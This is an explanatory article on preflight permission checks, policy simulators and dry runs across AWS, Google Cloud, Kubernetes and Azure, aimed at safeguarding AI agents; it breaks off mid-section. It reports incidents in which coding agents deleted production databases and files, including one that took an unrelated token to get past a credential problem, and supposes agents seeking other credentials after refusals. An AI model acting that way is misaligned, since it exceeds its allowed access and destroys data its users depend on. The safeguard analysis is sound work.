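# Preflight permission checks and dry runs for AI agents

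## What are preflight permission checks and dry runs?

A preflight check is any query that a person or program makes before an action to learn whether the system would permit it or what it would do. Operating systems and build tools have had such checks since the 1970s, and cloud platforms now have them for operations as serious as wiping a disk. AI agents are a newer kind of user. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop, such as shell commands or web APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests to a service). The model picks a call, ordinary software called the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. The harness can also block or alter a call. To do anything on a remote service, the agent also needs a credential, which is a key, token or role that lets its holder make requests.

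Suppose an agent is clearing out a cloud account on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and is about to delete a storage volume, which is a virtual disk. The sample request in *DeleteVolume*, AWS's reference page for this operation, contains only the action's name, the volume's identifier and the caller's authentication details. The identifier is a string of letters and digits that looks much the same whether the volume holds temporary files or a company's customer records.

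Four questions bear on whether the agent should go ahead: does its credential allow the action, what would the action change, is this the right target, and does anyone want it done?

Preflight checks address only the first two, which the system can work out from its access rules and the current state of its resources. Whether the target is the right one and whether anyone wants it deleted depend on what somebody intended, and the system usually has no record of that. A preview can help with the target indirectly, since an attentive reader may stop on seeing a volume named `prod-customers`, but only if they already know that production is off limits.

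### One deletion, four questions

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single API call.

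The agent had permission to make the request, so a permission check beforehand would have approved it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side of the story, Abdelwahab writes that the token was valid for everything in the account and that the API accepted the request as it would have accepted one from any deployment script.

It is harder to determine what the call would change, and the two accounts still differ on this. Crane, who wrote before any recovery, said the backups were stored in the same volume and were deleted with it. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, but the provider kept separate disaster copies offsite. Railway later recovered the data. A deletion from Railway's dashboard could be undone within 48 hours, but at that time the same deletion through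 the API had no such window. (Railway has since added it.) An accurate preview would have had to show all of this, though the request named only one volume. The loss of the backups was a side effect, which is a change that follows from an action but that the request does not name.

The agent deleted a production volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. When asked for an explanation afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported in July that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had also mistaken a production environment for a test one and wiped the database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

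*Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checks that run before an agent's action, describes an agent that emits an action *a* on a state *s* to bring about an intended effect *T*. A verifier inspects *a* and *s* and either admits or refuses the action. A refusal is a clean failure, since the agent learns of it and can try something else. If the action is admitted, executing it produces a realized effect *R*, and the failure is silent when *R* ≠ *T*. In these terms, a permission check affects whether there will be any *R*, and a preview estimates *R*. Neither supplies *T*, so someone has to specify it before anything runs to have something to compare the preview with.

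Writing people's intentions into the access rules lets a system check them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) shows how much detail those rules need. An instruction like "Handle my travel" leaves open the spending limit, the acceptable airports and whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. The paper recommends a layer that turns such instructions into named resources, permitted operations and limits that a machine can enforce. A permission check can then partly test whether an action matches what the user wanted. Nobody had written intentions into the access rules for the PocketOS token.

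### Three families of check

Authorization is the system's decision on whether a credential permits a given action on a given resource. The system decides by evaluating policies, which are written rules. A policy may contain a condition, which makes the decision depend on a fact such as the caller's network address or a tag on the resource. For example, an administrator might let an agent delete only volumes tagged "temporary".

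A permission query checks with the live system whether the caller may perform an action, without attempting it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across a cluster of machines, has a one-line command for this. In an example from Kubernetes' *Authorization*, a user types `kubectl auth can-i create deployments --namespace dev` and gets back "yes"; with `prod` in place of `dev`, the output is "no". (A deployment is a description of an application that the cluster should keep running, and a namespace is a named partition of the cluster.) The AWS request to delete a volume takes an optional flag called `DryRun`, which is also a permission query despite its name, because AWS describes it as a test of permissions only. The response is always an error, either `DryRunOperation` if the caller has the permissions or `UnauthorizedOperation` if not, and it doesn't include what the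 volume holds.

A policy simulator evaluates policies against a described request without sending it. The simulator for AWS's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), takes an identity, a list of actions and the resources they would touch, and marks each combination allowed or denied. According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, it can also show which policy produced an allow or an explicit deny, and an administrator can test a draft policy before attaching it to anyone. Because there is no real request, most of the facts that policy conditions depend on are missing. The simulator fills in a few about the caller's identity and organization, and the user has to supply the rest, such as an IP address or a date. AWS cautions that the results can differ from those in the live environment and advises checking there afterwards.

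A dry run is the real request or command, marked so that the system processes it part of the way and saves nothing. It is the only kind of preflight check that can show what would change. One common form is a plan, which lists the changes a tool would make. Railway's dashboard does this with a feature called staged changes. A user adds a service, edits a variable or removes a database, then reviews the list of differences and can drop any item from it. Nothing takes effect until the user presses deploy.

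### The stages of a request

How much a check can reveal depends on how far it follows the path of a real request. The details vary between systems, but the order of the steps is much the same, and Kubernetes documents its version clearly enough to use as the model.

1. Authentication. The system establishes who is calling, typically from a token or a certificate. A caller who fails here gets an error with the code 401.
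2. Authorization. The system compares the caller, the action and the resource with its policies. In Kubernetes the default is denial, and a refusal carries the code 403.
3. Validation. The system examines the content of the request. Kubernetes does this in two steps: modules called admission controllers, which can reject the object or modify it, and then routines that test whether the object is well formed.
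4. Saving the change. The system writes the new state to its store.
5. Later reactions. Other components notice the new state and act on it.

Authorization and validation check different parts of a request. Kubernetes' authorization step uses a short list of attributes, including the user, the verb ("create", "delete"), the type and name of the resource, and the namespace. Admission controllers, unlike the authorization step, can inspect the contents of the object. So a user may be allowed to create deployments in a namespace and still have a particular deployment rejected because an administrator has banned something in its contents.

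Later reactions are the easiest stage to forget because they usually happen after the caller has received a response. After Kubernetes saves a deployment, separate programs in the cluster read it and start the containers it describes. On AWS, a volume can stay in a "deleting" state for several minutes.

A permission query stops after authorization. The query is an authenticated request, so the answer normally applies to the credential that made it. A policy simulator reproduces the authorization step separately, using the policies and the facts the user entered, without sending the request being tested. A server-side dry run can go through authorization and validation, then stop just before saving.

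A tool on the user's own machine often computes a plan by comparing the current state with the desired one, and it may never submit the change to the server for authorization or validation. The plan can therefore correctly list changes that the caller has no permission to make. No check of any kind reaches the later reactions of other components, so a preview can include them only if someone has built in a prediction of what those components will do.

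### Early history

The oldest of these checks still in wide use is probably the Unix call `access()`, which lets a program test whether a user may read, write or execute a file. OpenBSD's *access, faccessat* traces it to an internal function in the first version of Unix. Ordinary programs could call it from around Version 6, and its first official release was in PWB/UNIX 1.0. It was meant for programs that run with more privilege than the person who started them and need to find out what that person could do unaided. The Linux manual's *access(2)* explains that the call tells a program whether the user who invoked it could open the file, not whether the program itself can. It also warns programmers to avoid the call for this purpose, because someone can tamper with the file in the short interval between the check and the opening, which creates a security hole. As a safer method, it suggests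 that the program temporarily take on the user's identity and try to open the file. Security holes of this type are now called time-of-check to time-of-use failures, and they affect cloud permissions as well as files.

Dry runs developed separately, in tools that carry out long sequences of commands. Make is a Unix program that rebuilds software after a change by working out which pieces are out of date. *Make*, Feldman's own description of the program, revised in 1986, recommends the `-n` option for finding out what Make would do, because it prints the commands without running them. The GNU version also accepts `--dry-run`, `--just-print` and `--recon` for the same option. According to the GNU manual, some commands still run under this option, including any line marked with a plus sign in the build file. Infrastructure tools later applied the idea to servers. Terraform, which creates and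 alters cloud resources to match a written description, has a `plan` command that lists what it would create, change or destroy, so an engineer can review the changes before applying them.

### Why agents raise the stakes

Most of these tools were developed for a person at a keyboard, or for a script that a person had written and tested. One way agents differ from both, and one that affects the value of a check, is speed. The PocketOS incident took nine seconds, which left no time for a colleague to object. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a more extreme case, an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removed a developer's files at more than 400 a second. When no person is in the loop, any check before the action has to happen inside the agent or its harness.

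Agents also tend to work with credentials that they did not choose and that are broader than the task requires. Users often give an agent their own credentials or access tokens, as *CAPMAS* (2026) points out, and the agent then holds all of the user's authority for a job that needs little of it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that one common type of broad GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of them with write access, in every repository that the user can access. Such excess is normal in cloud computing. The same paper cites a vendor's analysis in which identities used just 1% of the permissions they held.

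Excess permissions make the permission query in particular less informative. If a credential permits nearly everything, the query returns "yes" for nearly everything, so a "yes" does not distinguish a sensible action from a disastrous one. The answer is more informative when someone has deliberately narrowed the credential, because it then reflects a choice about what the agent should do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that the harness has to decide which process receives which credential, and that the more general an interface is, the less anyone should infer from an operation being available.

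The agent may not know what its credential permits, and often the owner does not know either. Crane created the PocketOS token to add and remove web domains. He did not know it could delete volumes, and would not have stored it if anyone had told him. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer narrower tokens, but it concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A permission query for volume deletion would have returned "yes" both a month earlier and on the day of the incident. That answer would have given the agent one more reason to proceed, but it would have given Crane a reason to delete the token.

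## How can an agent ask whether an action is permitted?

The method depends on the platform. Google Cloud and Kubernetes accept permission queries on the live system. AWS has a policy simulator and, for virtual servers and disks, the `DryRun` flag. Microsoft Azure can list a caller's permissions, but the caller must usually work out whether they cover a particular action. AWS has the most layered rules of the four, and its simulator's results are hard to interpret without knowing those rules.

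### How AWS reaches a decision

Several people may have written rules that affect a single AWS request. An administrator attaches an identity-based policy to a user or role to list what that identity may do. A role is an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily, for a period called a session. The owner of a storage bucket can attach a resource-based policy that lists who may use the bucket. A permissions boundary caps what an identity's own policies can grant. Whoever requests temporary credentials can include a session policy in the request to narrow what that session may do. A company with many accounts can also limit all of them with service control policies, which restrict the identities in each account, and resource control policies, which restrict access to each account's resources.

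AWS (2025), in documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, gives the order in which the enforcement code works through these:

1. Explicit deny. The code searches every applicable policy for a statement that denies the request. One is enough to refuse it, whatever the other policies allow.
2. Organization limits. The resource control policies and then the service control policies must each contain an allow. An account with no such policies passes this step.
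3. Resource-based policy. For most resources, an allow here can stand in for an allow in the identity's own policies.
4. Identity-based policies. If the resource's policy has not granted access, at least one of these must.
5. Permissions boundary. If the identity has one, it must allow the action too.
6. Session policy. The same goes for this, if anyone set one.

AWS denies requests by default for every caller except the account's root user. A request that no policy allows or forbids therefore gets an implicit deny.

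The third step is less simple than it looks, because its effect depends on whom the resource's policy names. If a bucket policy names the agent's role, the permissions boundary and the session policy still apply. If it names the agent's particular session, a missing allow in either of them no longer matters. For a role session working within one account, the whole procedure comes to roughly this:

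```
permitted = no policy explicitly denies it
        AND the organization's limits allow it
        AND ( a resource policy grants it to this very session
              OR ( (an identity policy OR a resource policy allows it)
                   AND the boundary allows it
                   AND the session policy allows it ) )
```

A missing permissions boundary or session policy counts as allowing the action. Some resources are stricter, such as encryption keys, whose own policies must explicitly allow the caller.

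Suppose an engineer has a role that may delete any volume, and starts an agent under that role with a session policy that allows only snapshots (saved copies of a disk). The agent can't delete anything, but if it could read the policy attached to its role, it would see deletion listed as allowed. A tool that combines the policies is useful because no single one contains the answer.

### The AWS policy simulator

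The simulator has two modes. In Principal mode, it loads the policies attached to a selected user, group or role. In Custom mode, the user supplies the policy text, so an administrator can test a draft. Programs call `SimulatePrincipalPolicy` for the first mode and `SimulateCustomPolicy` for the second. The resources in the request don't have to exist.

Take an agent whose role may delete only volumes with the tag `purpose=temporary`. It could send this request:

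```
aws iam simulate-principal-policy \
  --policy-source-arn arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/cleanup-agent \
  --action-names ec2:DeleteVolume
```

The response, cut to its main fields, would look like this:

```
"EvalActionName": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
"EvalDecision": "implicitDeny",
"MatchedStatements": [],
"MissingContextValues": ["aws:ResourceTag/purpose"]
```

This denial means only that the request did not include the tag. AWS's *How to simulate policies* explains that a simulation with a missing condition value still runs and returns an implicit deny, along with the names of the missing values. A program that reads only the decision would mistake this for a real refusal. The agent can avoid the problem by first calling `GetContextKeysForPrincipalPolicy`, which lists the facts the policies depend on.

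If the agent repeats the request and adds `purpose=temporary`, the decision changes to `allowed`. This means only that the policies permit deleting a volume with that tag. The simulator doesn't check the real volume's tags, so if the agent guessed the tag, the result may not apply to that volume.

The response contains one of three decisions. For `allowed`, it also gives the line and column of the policy statement responsible. For `explicitDeny`, it gives only the statement that denies the action, even if several others allow it. For `implicitDeny`, there is usually no statement to give. AWS's *simulate-custom-policy* illustrates `allowed` and `implicitDeny` with a policy that allows any operation on DynamoDB, a database service, after noon on 16 August 2018. The result for a backup is `allowed` if the caller supplies a date in April 2019 and `implicitDeny` if the date is in April 2014.

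An implicit deny may be an oversight, and an administrator can usually fix it by adding an allow rule. An explicit deny is more likely to be deliberate, because somebody had to write it, and adding allow rules will not override it.

When an agent checks many resources at once, the simulator now returns one overall decision for each action, which is the most restrictive decision across all the resources. If an agent checks ten volumes and a policy explicitly denies deletion of one, the overall decision is `explicitDeny`, even though the other nine may be allowed. The agent has to look in the `ResourceSpecificResults` field for each volume's own result. Before AWS changed this, the response had one entry per resource, each with the same combined decision, so older scripts may look in the wrong place.

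An administrator can also leave a policy out of the simulation to check whether it is blocking an action. Suppose an identity can't delete a role because of its permissions boundary. The administrator excludes the boundary, adds a policy that allows the deletion and runs the simulation again. If the result is an allow, only the boundary was blocking the deletion. The simulation doesn't change the policies in force.

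A cloud agent often works in a role session, but AWS's *simulate-principal-policy* accepts only a user, group or role. The agent has to name the underlying role instead, so the simulation leaves out any session policy that narrows its access. In the example of the engineer's agent, the simulator would report a deletion as allowed even though AWS would refuse it.

### Google Cloud's permission test

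Google Cloud's equivalent is much easier to use. Most of its resources have a method called `testIamPermissions`. The caller sends a list of permissions and gets back the ones it holds on that resource. Google Cloud's *Test permissions for custom user interfaces* has an example in which a user may view a project but not delete it. The request goes to the project itself and contains:

```
{"permissions": ["resourcemanager.projects.get",
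                 "resourcemanager.projects.delete"]}
```

The response is:

```
{"permissions": ["resourcemanager.projects.get"]}
```

The only sign of refusal is that the second permission is missing from the response, so the agent has to compare the list it sent with the list it received. The response doesn't include a reason or identify the policy responsible. The agent also needs to know the exact name of the permission each planned action requires, because Google Cloud does not accept wildcards such as `storage.*`.

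According to Google Cloud's *Method: models.testIamPermissions*, which covers the version of the call for models, a query about a resource that doesn't exist returns an empty set of permissions instead of an error. An agent that mistypes a name could therefore conclude that it lacks permission and seek more access.

Google designed the method for user interfaces, and its own web console uses it to decide which resources and functions to show each user. Hiding a button requires less certainty than approving a deletion, and Google warns against relying on the method for authorization decisions.

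### Kubernetes access reviews

The Kubernetes command `kubectl auth can-i` is a convenient form of an API call named `SelfSubjectAccessReview`. The caller creates a small object that describes the action, and the server returns the object with a verdict filled in. An agent that wants to delete a claim on storage in the production namespace might send:

```
apiVersion: authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: SelfSubjectAccessReview
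spec:
  resourceAttributes:
    verb: delete
    resource: persistentvolumeclaims
    name: orders-db
    namespace: prod
```

and receive:

```
status:
  allowed: false
```

The API server's authorization layer decides the answer, whatever kind of rules the cluster uses. That layer can contain several modules, which the server checks in a fixed order. Each module approves the request, denies it or makes no decision, and the first approval or denial is final. If no module makes a decision, the server refuses the request. One common module, role-based access control, has only rules that grant access. In a cluster that uses only this module, a "no" therefore means that nobody has granted the permission, like an implicit deny in AWS.

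Kubernetes also avoids most of AWS's trouble with missing facts. Its authorization step uses so few attributes that the caller can include the relevant ones in the query, and the agent doesn't have to guess at tags or network addresses. However, the review, like authorization itself, doesn't check the object's contents.

A related call, `SubjectAccessReview`, checks any user's permissions, and an administrator can get the same result by adding `--as` and a name to the command. A harness can therefore use its own credential to check an agent's permissions without involving the agent.

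For an overview of everything it may do, an agent can use `SelfSubjectRulesReview`. The request contains only a namespace. The response is a list of rules, each combining verbs with types of resource:

```
status:
  incomplete: false
  resourceRules:
  - verbs: ["get", "list"]
    apiGroups: [""]
    resources: ["pods"]
```

Here the agent may read pods, which are groups of running containers, and nothing else. The list of rules can be incomplete because a cluster can hand some authorization decisions to an outside program, which may be able to judge individual requests but not list everything it would accept. According to Red Hat's *SelfSubjectRulesReview [authorization.k8s.io/v1]*, a rule on the list is safe to rely on even when the list is incomplete, since rules only add permissions. But if `incomplete` is true, an action missing from the list may still be allowed.

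An agent could reasonably fetch the list at the start of a task to plan around what is available, then check each important action individually. Red Hat recommends the list for similarly limited purposes: helping users understand their access, or showing and hiding buttons. It advises against letting other systems use the list to make authorization decisions, partly because a saved copy can include permissions that no longer apply.

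### Azure's closest equivalent

For ordinary cloud resources, Azure's nearest match is `list_for_resource`, which gets all the permissions the caller has for a resource, according to Microsoft's *azure.mgmt.authorization.v2022_05_01_preview.operations module*. The request identifies the resource by its group, type and name but doesn't specify an action, so the agent has to determine from the returned permissions whether its action is allowed.

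An agent that reads Azure role definitions to find out whether an action is permitted needs to check all of its roles. Each role has a list of Actions, which may contain wildcards, and a list of NotActions to subtract from them. Suppose one role has `*` (everything) under Actions and disk deletion under NotActions. On its own, this role does not permit the agent to delete a disk. But NotActions only subtract from the same role's Actions, and Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* describes permissions as the sum of all a caller's roles. If the agent has a second role that includes disk deletion, it can delete the disk despite the first role's NotActions.

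When Azure receives a live request, it checks for deny assignments before considering any role, and a deny assignment blocks the request. If a role includes the action, Azure then evaluates any conditions attached to the role assignment. An agent working from a list of permissions has to account for both deny assignments and conditions. Microsoft's *Quickstart* explains how a person can view role and deny assignments together on the portal's Check access page, but that page, too, lists assignments without showing whether a particular action is permitted.

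Microsoft has a service that checks whether an action is permitted. Its client library, *checkaccess-v2-go-sdk* (2024), returns the verdict as `Allowed`, `NotAllowed` or `Denied`. However, the library is meant for Azure resource providers, the services that manage the resources, not for their customers' programs.

A caller can ask directly whether an action is permitted in Entra, Microsoft's directory of users and groups. *Using the estimateAccess method to determine permissions on Entra objects*, a post on michev.info, describes a beta call that accepts one or more pairs of action and scope and returns a decision. The post's example tests `microsoft.directory/users/basic/update`, the right to edit a user's basic details, and the call returns that it is allowed. The call only covers permissions on Entra objects, so it would not help an agent check whether it may delete a disk.

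### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | Source of the answer | What one request covers | Permission needed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS policy simulator | Separate evaluator | Many actions on many resources | `iam:SimulatePrincipalPolicy` or `iam:SimulateCustomPolicy` |
| Google Cloud `testIamPermissions` | Live service | Many permissions on one resource | None |
| Kubernetes `SelfSubjectAccessReview` | Live authorization layer | One action | Normally open to every logged-in user |
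| Kubernetes `SelfSubjectRulesReview` | Live authorization layer | All known rules in one namespace | Normally open to every logged-in user |
| Azure `list_for_resource` | Live service supplies the list, caller interprets it | All permissions on one resource | Probably `Microsoft.Authorization/permissions/read` |

In Kubernetes, a review is itself an API request, and Kubernetes refuses requests by default, so some rule has to permit it. A standard cluster has a built-in role, `system:basic-user`, that permits it for everyone who has logged in. For Azure, Microsoft lists a permission for reading the caller's permissions at a given scope, and its description closely matches the call.

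An answer from the live system is generally more useful than one from a simulator, because the live system already has the policies and at least some of the facts that a simulator's user has to supply. A simulator also works on draft policies, so it suits the person designing an agent's access better than the agent itself.

### Permission to ask

An AWS agent with a tightly restricted role often can't use the simulator. If its role only allows it to delete temporary volumes, a call to `SimulatePrincipalPolicy` fails because no policy allows that call. The agent could easily mistake this refusal for a sign that it may not delete the volume. An agent with an administrator's credential can use the simulator, but it learns little from the answers because its access is so broad. The agents that would learn the most from a permission query are therefore the most likely to be denied it, unless someone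 included the query in their access.

AWS restricts `SimulatePrincipalPolicy` because anyone who can use it without limits can find out the permissions of every user and role in the account. An attacker who has broken into one identity with few permissions could use this information to choose which credential to steal next. AWS regards Custom mode as less sensitive because the caller must already have the text of the policies.

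AWS's *Permissions for using the policy simulator* gives the example of letting a user named Bob simulate only the policies of a user named Alice. An administrator could use the same technique to let an agent's role simulate only its own policies, so the agent could check most of its own rights without learning anybody else's.

Even then, the simulator would tell the agent only whether a service control policy allows or denies an action. It withholds the statement responsible and the names of any missing facts that only such a policy uses. AWS cites security as the reason without elaborating, but these details could plausibly help a caller evade a policy. For example, a caller who knew that an organization allowed deletions only from certain network addresses would know what to imitate. The agent is therefore left with an unexplained denial it can't investigate. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*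 tells people to ask their organization's administrator whether one of these policies is blocking a request, and an agent would have to do the same.

Google Cloud and Kubernetes can be more permissive with callers who ask only about their own permissions, because a caller could learn most of the same information by attempting each action. The query reveals little extra, but it lets a thief with a stolen key learn this information faster and with less chance of being noticed. Google's method can't check other users' permissions, and Kubernetes requires a separate permission to impersonate another user with the `--as` option.

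### Asking first or simply trying

An agent can also skip the query, attempt the action and read the error if the system refuses. This is one of the most reliable tests of permission, because the request carries the agent's real network address and session and involves the real resource with its real tags. No time passes between the check and the action, which is why the Linux manual recommends trying to open a file instead of calling `access()` first. A refusal at the authorization stage doesn't change the resource, because the server stops before it saves anything.

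The trouble is with the other result. If the agent does have permission, the test has deleted the volume.

Attempting an action is a safe way to check permission when success would be acceptable, meaning someone wants the action done, the agent has the right target, and any damage would be easy to undo. For example, an agent told to restart a particular test server can send the restart and read the response. Trying actions to find out what a credential can do is unsafe, as when the PocketOS agent learned that its token could delete volumes by deleting one.

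Read-only requests are usually safe to attempt, but some return sensitive data. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets, and a request to list them returns their contents. An agent that lists secrets only to test its permission will, if allowed, end up with the passwords in its context and possibly in the harness's logs. Running `kubectl auth can-i list secrets` checks the permission without returning the secrets.

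Asking first is also better when a task has several steps. Suppose an agent is moving a database to a new disk and has permission to detach the old disk but not to attach the new one. If it tries each step without checking, it discovers the missing permission only after the database is offline. Google's method can check both permissions in one request if they apply to the same resource, and the AWS simulator can do so even if they apply to different resources. In Kubernetes, the agent would send one access review per step. The agent still has to handle refusals during the task, because its permissions may change after the check.

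## Why can a permission check give the wrong answer?

A permission check can give a false allow, where it returns "permitted" for a request that the live system would refuse, or a false deny, where it returns "refused" for a request that the live system would permit. Most of these errors arise because the check and the live system use different facts or policies.

### A production volume that the agent takes for staging

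Suppose a role may delete volumes only if they have the tag `env=staging`. The relevant part of its policy would be:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/env": "staging"}} }
```

An agent with this role finds a volume, `vol-0abc`, that it takes for a leftover from staging. In fact the volume holds production data and has the tag `env=production`. The agent runs the AWS simulator before deleting anything. The simulator doesn't look up the volume's tags, so the agent enters the tag it believes is there:

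```
aws iam simulate-principal-policy \
  --policy-source-arn arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/cleanup-agent \
  --action-names ec2:DeleteVolume \
  --resource-arns arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:123456789012:volume/vol-0abc \
  --context-entries "ContextKeyName=aws:ResourceTag/env,ContextKeyType=string,ContextKeyValues=staging"
```

The check returns `allowed` because "staging" in the request matches "staging" in the policy. It doesn't catch the mistake because the mistake is in one of its inputs.

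Alternatively, the agent could send the deletion with the `DryRun` flag, so that AWS tests its permission on the real volume:

```
aws ec2 delete-volume --volume-id vol-0abc --dry-run
```

This time the agent supplies only the volume's identifier. For a live request, AWS looks up information about the resource, which can include its tags. It should find the `env=production` tag and return `UnauthorizedOperation`.

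The simulator is right whenever the tag that the agent enters is the real one:

| Real tag | Tag entered | Simulator | Live system | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| staging | staging | `allowed` | permits | none |
| production | production | `implicitDeny` | refuses | none |
| production | staging | `allowed` | refuses | false allow |
| staging | production | `implicitDeny` | permits | false deny |
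| staging | none | `implicitDeny` | permits | false deny |

Suppose an agent believes 100 volumes are for staging and is right about 95 of them. It enters "staging" for each one, and the simulator returns `allowed` for all 100, including the five production volumes. The agent should still be only 95% confident that any given volume is for staging, because the simulator would have returned the same result for a production volume. `DryRun` would return refusals for the five production volumes. The simulation does confirm that the policy lets this role delete staging volumes.

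A false allow does not delete anything by itself. If the agent then sends the real request, AWS checks the real tag and refuses. But the agent, or a person approving its plan, may take `allowed` as confirmation that the volume belongs to staging. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by finding another token. An agent that did the same after AWS refused its request would be looking for a way to delete a production volume that it believed, because of the check, belonged to staging.

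People can misread these results too. In AWS's *Test Resource-Level Permissions Using the IAM Policy Simulator*, a walkthrough of an older version of the simulator, an administrator checks the access of an engineer named Sam, who may stop or terminate only servers with the tag `Stage=Development`. The administrator enters "Development" when setting up a test of launching servers, and the simulator copies the value into the tests of stopping and terminating them. The simulator eventually reports all the actions as allowed, and the walkthrough concludes that Sam can start, stop and terminate servers, although this is true only of servers with the right tag.

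An agent can avoid the error by reading the volume's tags first and copying them into the simulation. On Google Cloud, Policy Troubleshooter looks up the tags itself. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot IAM permissions*, the caller gives an identity, a resource and a permission. The response lists the tags that apply to the resource and shows whether each condition in the relevant policies is met.

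### Tags that a service ignores

AWS's policy simulator can give a wrong answer even with the correct tag. Some AWS services let users tag a resource but don't support access rules based on tags. AWS's *How can I control access with resource tags in an IAM policy?* gives the example of hosted zones in Route 53, which hold the address records for a web domain. The simulator doesn't check whether a service supports a given condition in identity-based or resource-based policies, so it evaluates the tag anyway.

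If a role may delete hosted zones only when they have the tag `env=staging`, the simulator returns `allowed` for a zone with that tag. The live service doesn't check the tag, so the condition fails and AWS refuses the deletion. The simulator's answer is a fairly harmless false allow.

A false deny is usually an inconvenience to an agent that wants to act, but it is more serious when it hides the failure of a safeguard. Suppose an agent's role may delete any hosted zone, and an administrator adds a rule that denies deletion of anything with the tag `env=production`. The simulator returns `explicitDeny` for a production zone, so the administrator concludes that the zone is safe. On the live system, the rule's condition never matches, so the agent can still delete the zone.

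According to AWS, the simulator does account for service support when it evaluates service control policies. An administrator who put the same deny rule in one of those policies would be more likely to discover that it doesn't work.

### Policies missing from the simulation

When a simulation leaves out a policy, the type of error often depends on what that policy does. Omitting a policy that can only restrict access causes a false allow, while omitting one that grants access causes a false deny. A resource-based policy can restrict or grant access, so omitting it can cause either error.

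| Missing from the simulation | Reason | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Resource control policies | The simulator doesn't support them | False allow |
| Session policies | The simulator accepts a role as the caller, but not a session | False allow |
| VPC endpoint policies, which limit requests made over a private connection to AWS | AWS warns that results can differ | False allow |
| Effects of role chaining, the use of one role to take on another | AWS warns that results can differ | AWS doesn't specify |
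| Resource-based policies | The API doesn't fetch them | Either |

The last row probably matters most in practice, because policies on storage buckets are common. According to AWS's *SimulatePrincipalPolicy*, a simulation includes a resource policy only if the caller supplies its text. Suppose an agent's role has no policy for reading a bucket in its own account, but the bucket's policy grants the role access. A simulation without the bucket's policy returns `implicitDeny`, though the agent can read the bucket. The agent may then ask for a permission it doesn't need, and somebody may grant it. If the role's policy allows deletion and the bucket's policy forbids it, leaving out the bucket's policy produces a false allow.

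A simulation can include only one resource policy, which the simulator treats as attached to every resource in the request. An agent that checks ten buckets at once and supplies the first bucket's policy may therefore get wrong answers for the other nine. The console can fetch a resource's policy only for storage buckets, message queues, notification topics and archive vaults.

When a role in one account tries to use a resource in another, AWS requires both the role's policy and the resource's policy to grant access. Akaike (2026), in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*, found that the console simulator has no field for the resource's owner. It treats another account's bucket as if it were in the caller's own account and reports success even if the other account has granted nothing.

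The API does have such a field. Akaike set up two roles with identical policies and, in a second account, a bucket whose policy named only one of the roles. When Akaike supplied the bucket's owner and policy, the simulator returned `allowed` for the named role and `implicitDeny` for the other.

That result may not be reliable because, according to AWS's documentation, the simulator doesn't support resource-based policies for roles. A developer called timkins666 tried a similar simulation of a role and got an error that the caller must be a user. The developer worked around this by submitting the role's policies as text and naming a made-up user as the caller. Cloud agents usually work through roles, so this limitation affects them more than it affects people who log in as users.

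### Old documentation for a changed tool

In July 2026 AWS changed how its IAM policy simulator handles service control policies, which a company might use to ban all activity outside the Tokyo region. Before the change, the simulator didn't correctly evaluate policies with conditions like that, so it could return `allowed` for an action in Virginia that the live system would refuse.

Akaike tested the new version with this rule. The check for reading a file returned `explicitDeny` with the region set to `us-east-1` (Virginia) and `allowed` with `ap-northeast-1` (Tokyo). The caller still supplies the region, as it does the tag in the volume example, but an agent is less likely to get the region wrong because it normally has to choose one to send the real request.

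Older instructions for AWS's IAM policy simulator remain online. AWS's *How do I use the IAM policy simulator to test IAM policies* still lists service control policies with conditions as something the simulator can't test. An edition of the user guide for AWS's China regions lists the same limit, which may still apply there. According to that edition, the simulator also ignores a condition if its value is empty, and the results might then be unreliable. In the current version, a missing value leads to an implicit deny. An agent that learned from the older pages could therefore misread the current version's results.

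The console still doesn't let an administrator set a fact that only a service control policy uses, so it can't test the Tokyo rule for a particular region. The API accepts the region, but if the agent leaves it out, the response doesn't list it as missing. An agent that works entirely in Tokyo could get a false deny this way and not know to try again with the region included.

### Actions that need several permissions

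A check can also be right about the permission it tests but miss another that the action requires. Launching a virtual server on AWS requires access to as many as six kinds of resource, including a disk image, a network interface and a subnet. In the walkthrough about Sam, the policy covered only four of the six, and the simulator correctly denied the launch. It could do so because AWS had added a list of the resources this action requires. If an API caller leaves one out, the simulator returns an error that names it.

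Many stored files are encrypted, and reading one requires permission to use the encryption key as well as permission to read the file. timkins666 points out that the simulator doesn't take the key into account. An agent can therefore get `allowed` for reading a file and then fail to read it. To catch this beforehand, the agent has to run a separate simulation for the key.

A few Kubernetes actions have extra requirements of this kind. An administrator gives a user a role by creating an object called a role binding. Besides permission to create that object, the administrator may need a permission named `bind` for that role. An agent that checks only whether it can create role bindings may get "yes" and still be unable to grant the intended role.

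### Kubernetes rules outside the authorization layer

The rule about staging volumes would cause a different problem in Kubernetes. Suppose an administrator wants to let an agent delete storage claims only if they have the label `env=staging`. Kubernetes' authorization step considers a claim's name and namespace but not its labels, so the administrator would normally put the rule in an admission controller.

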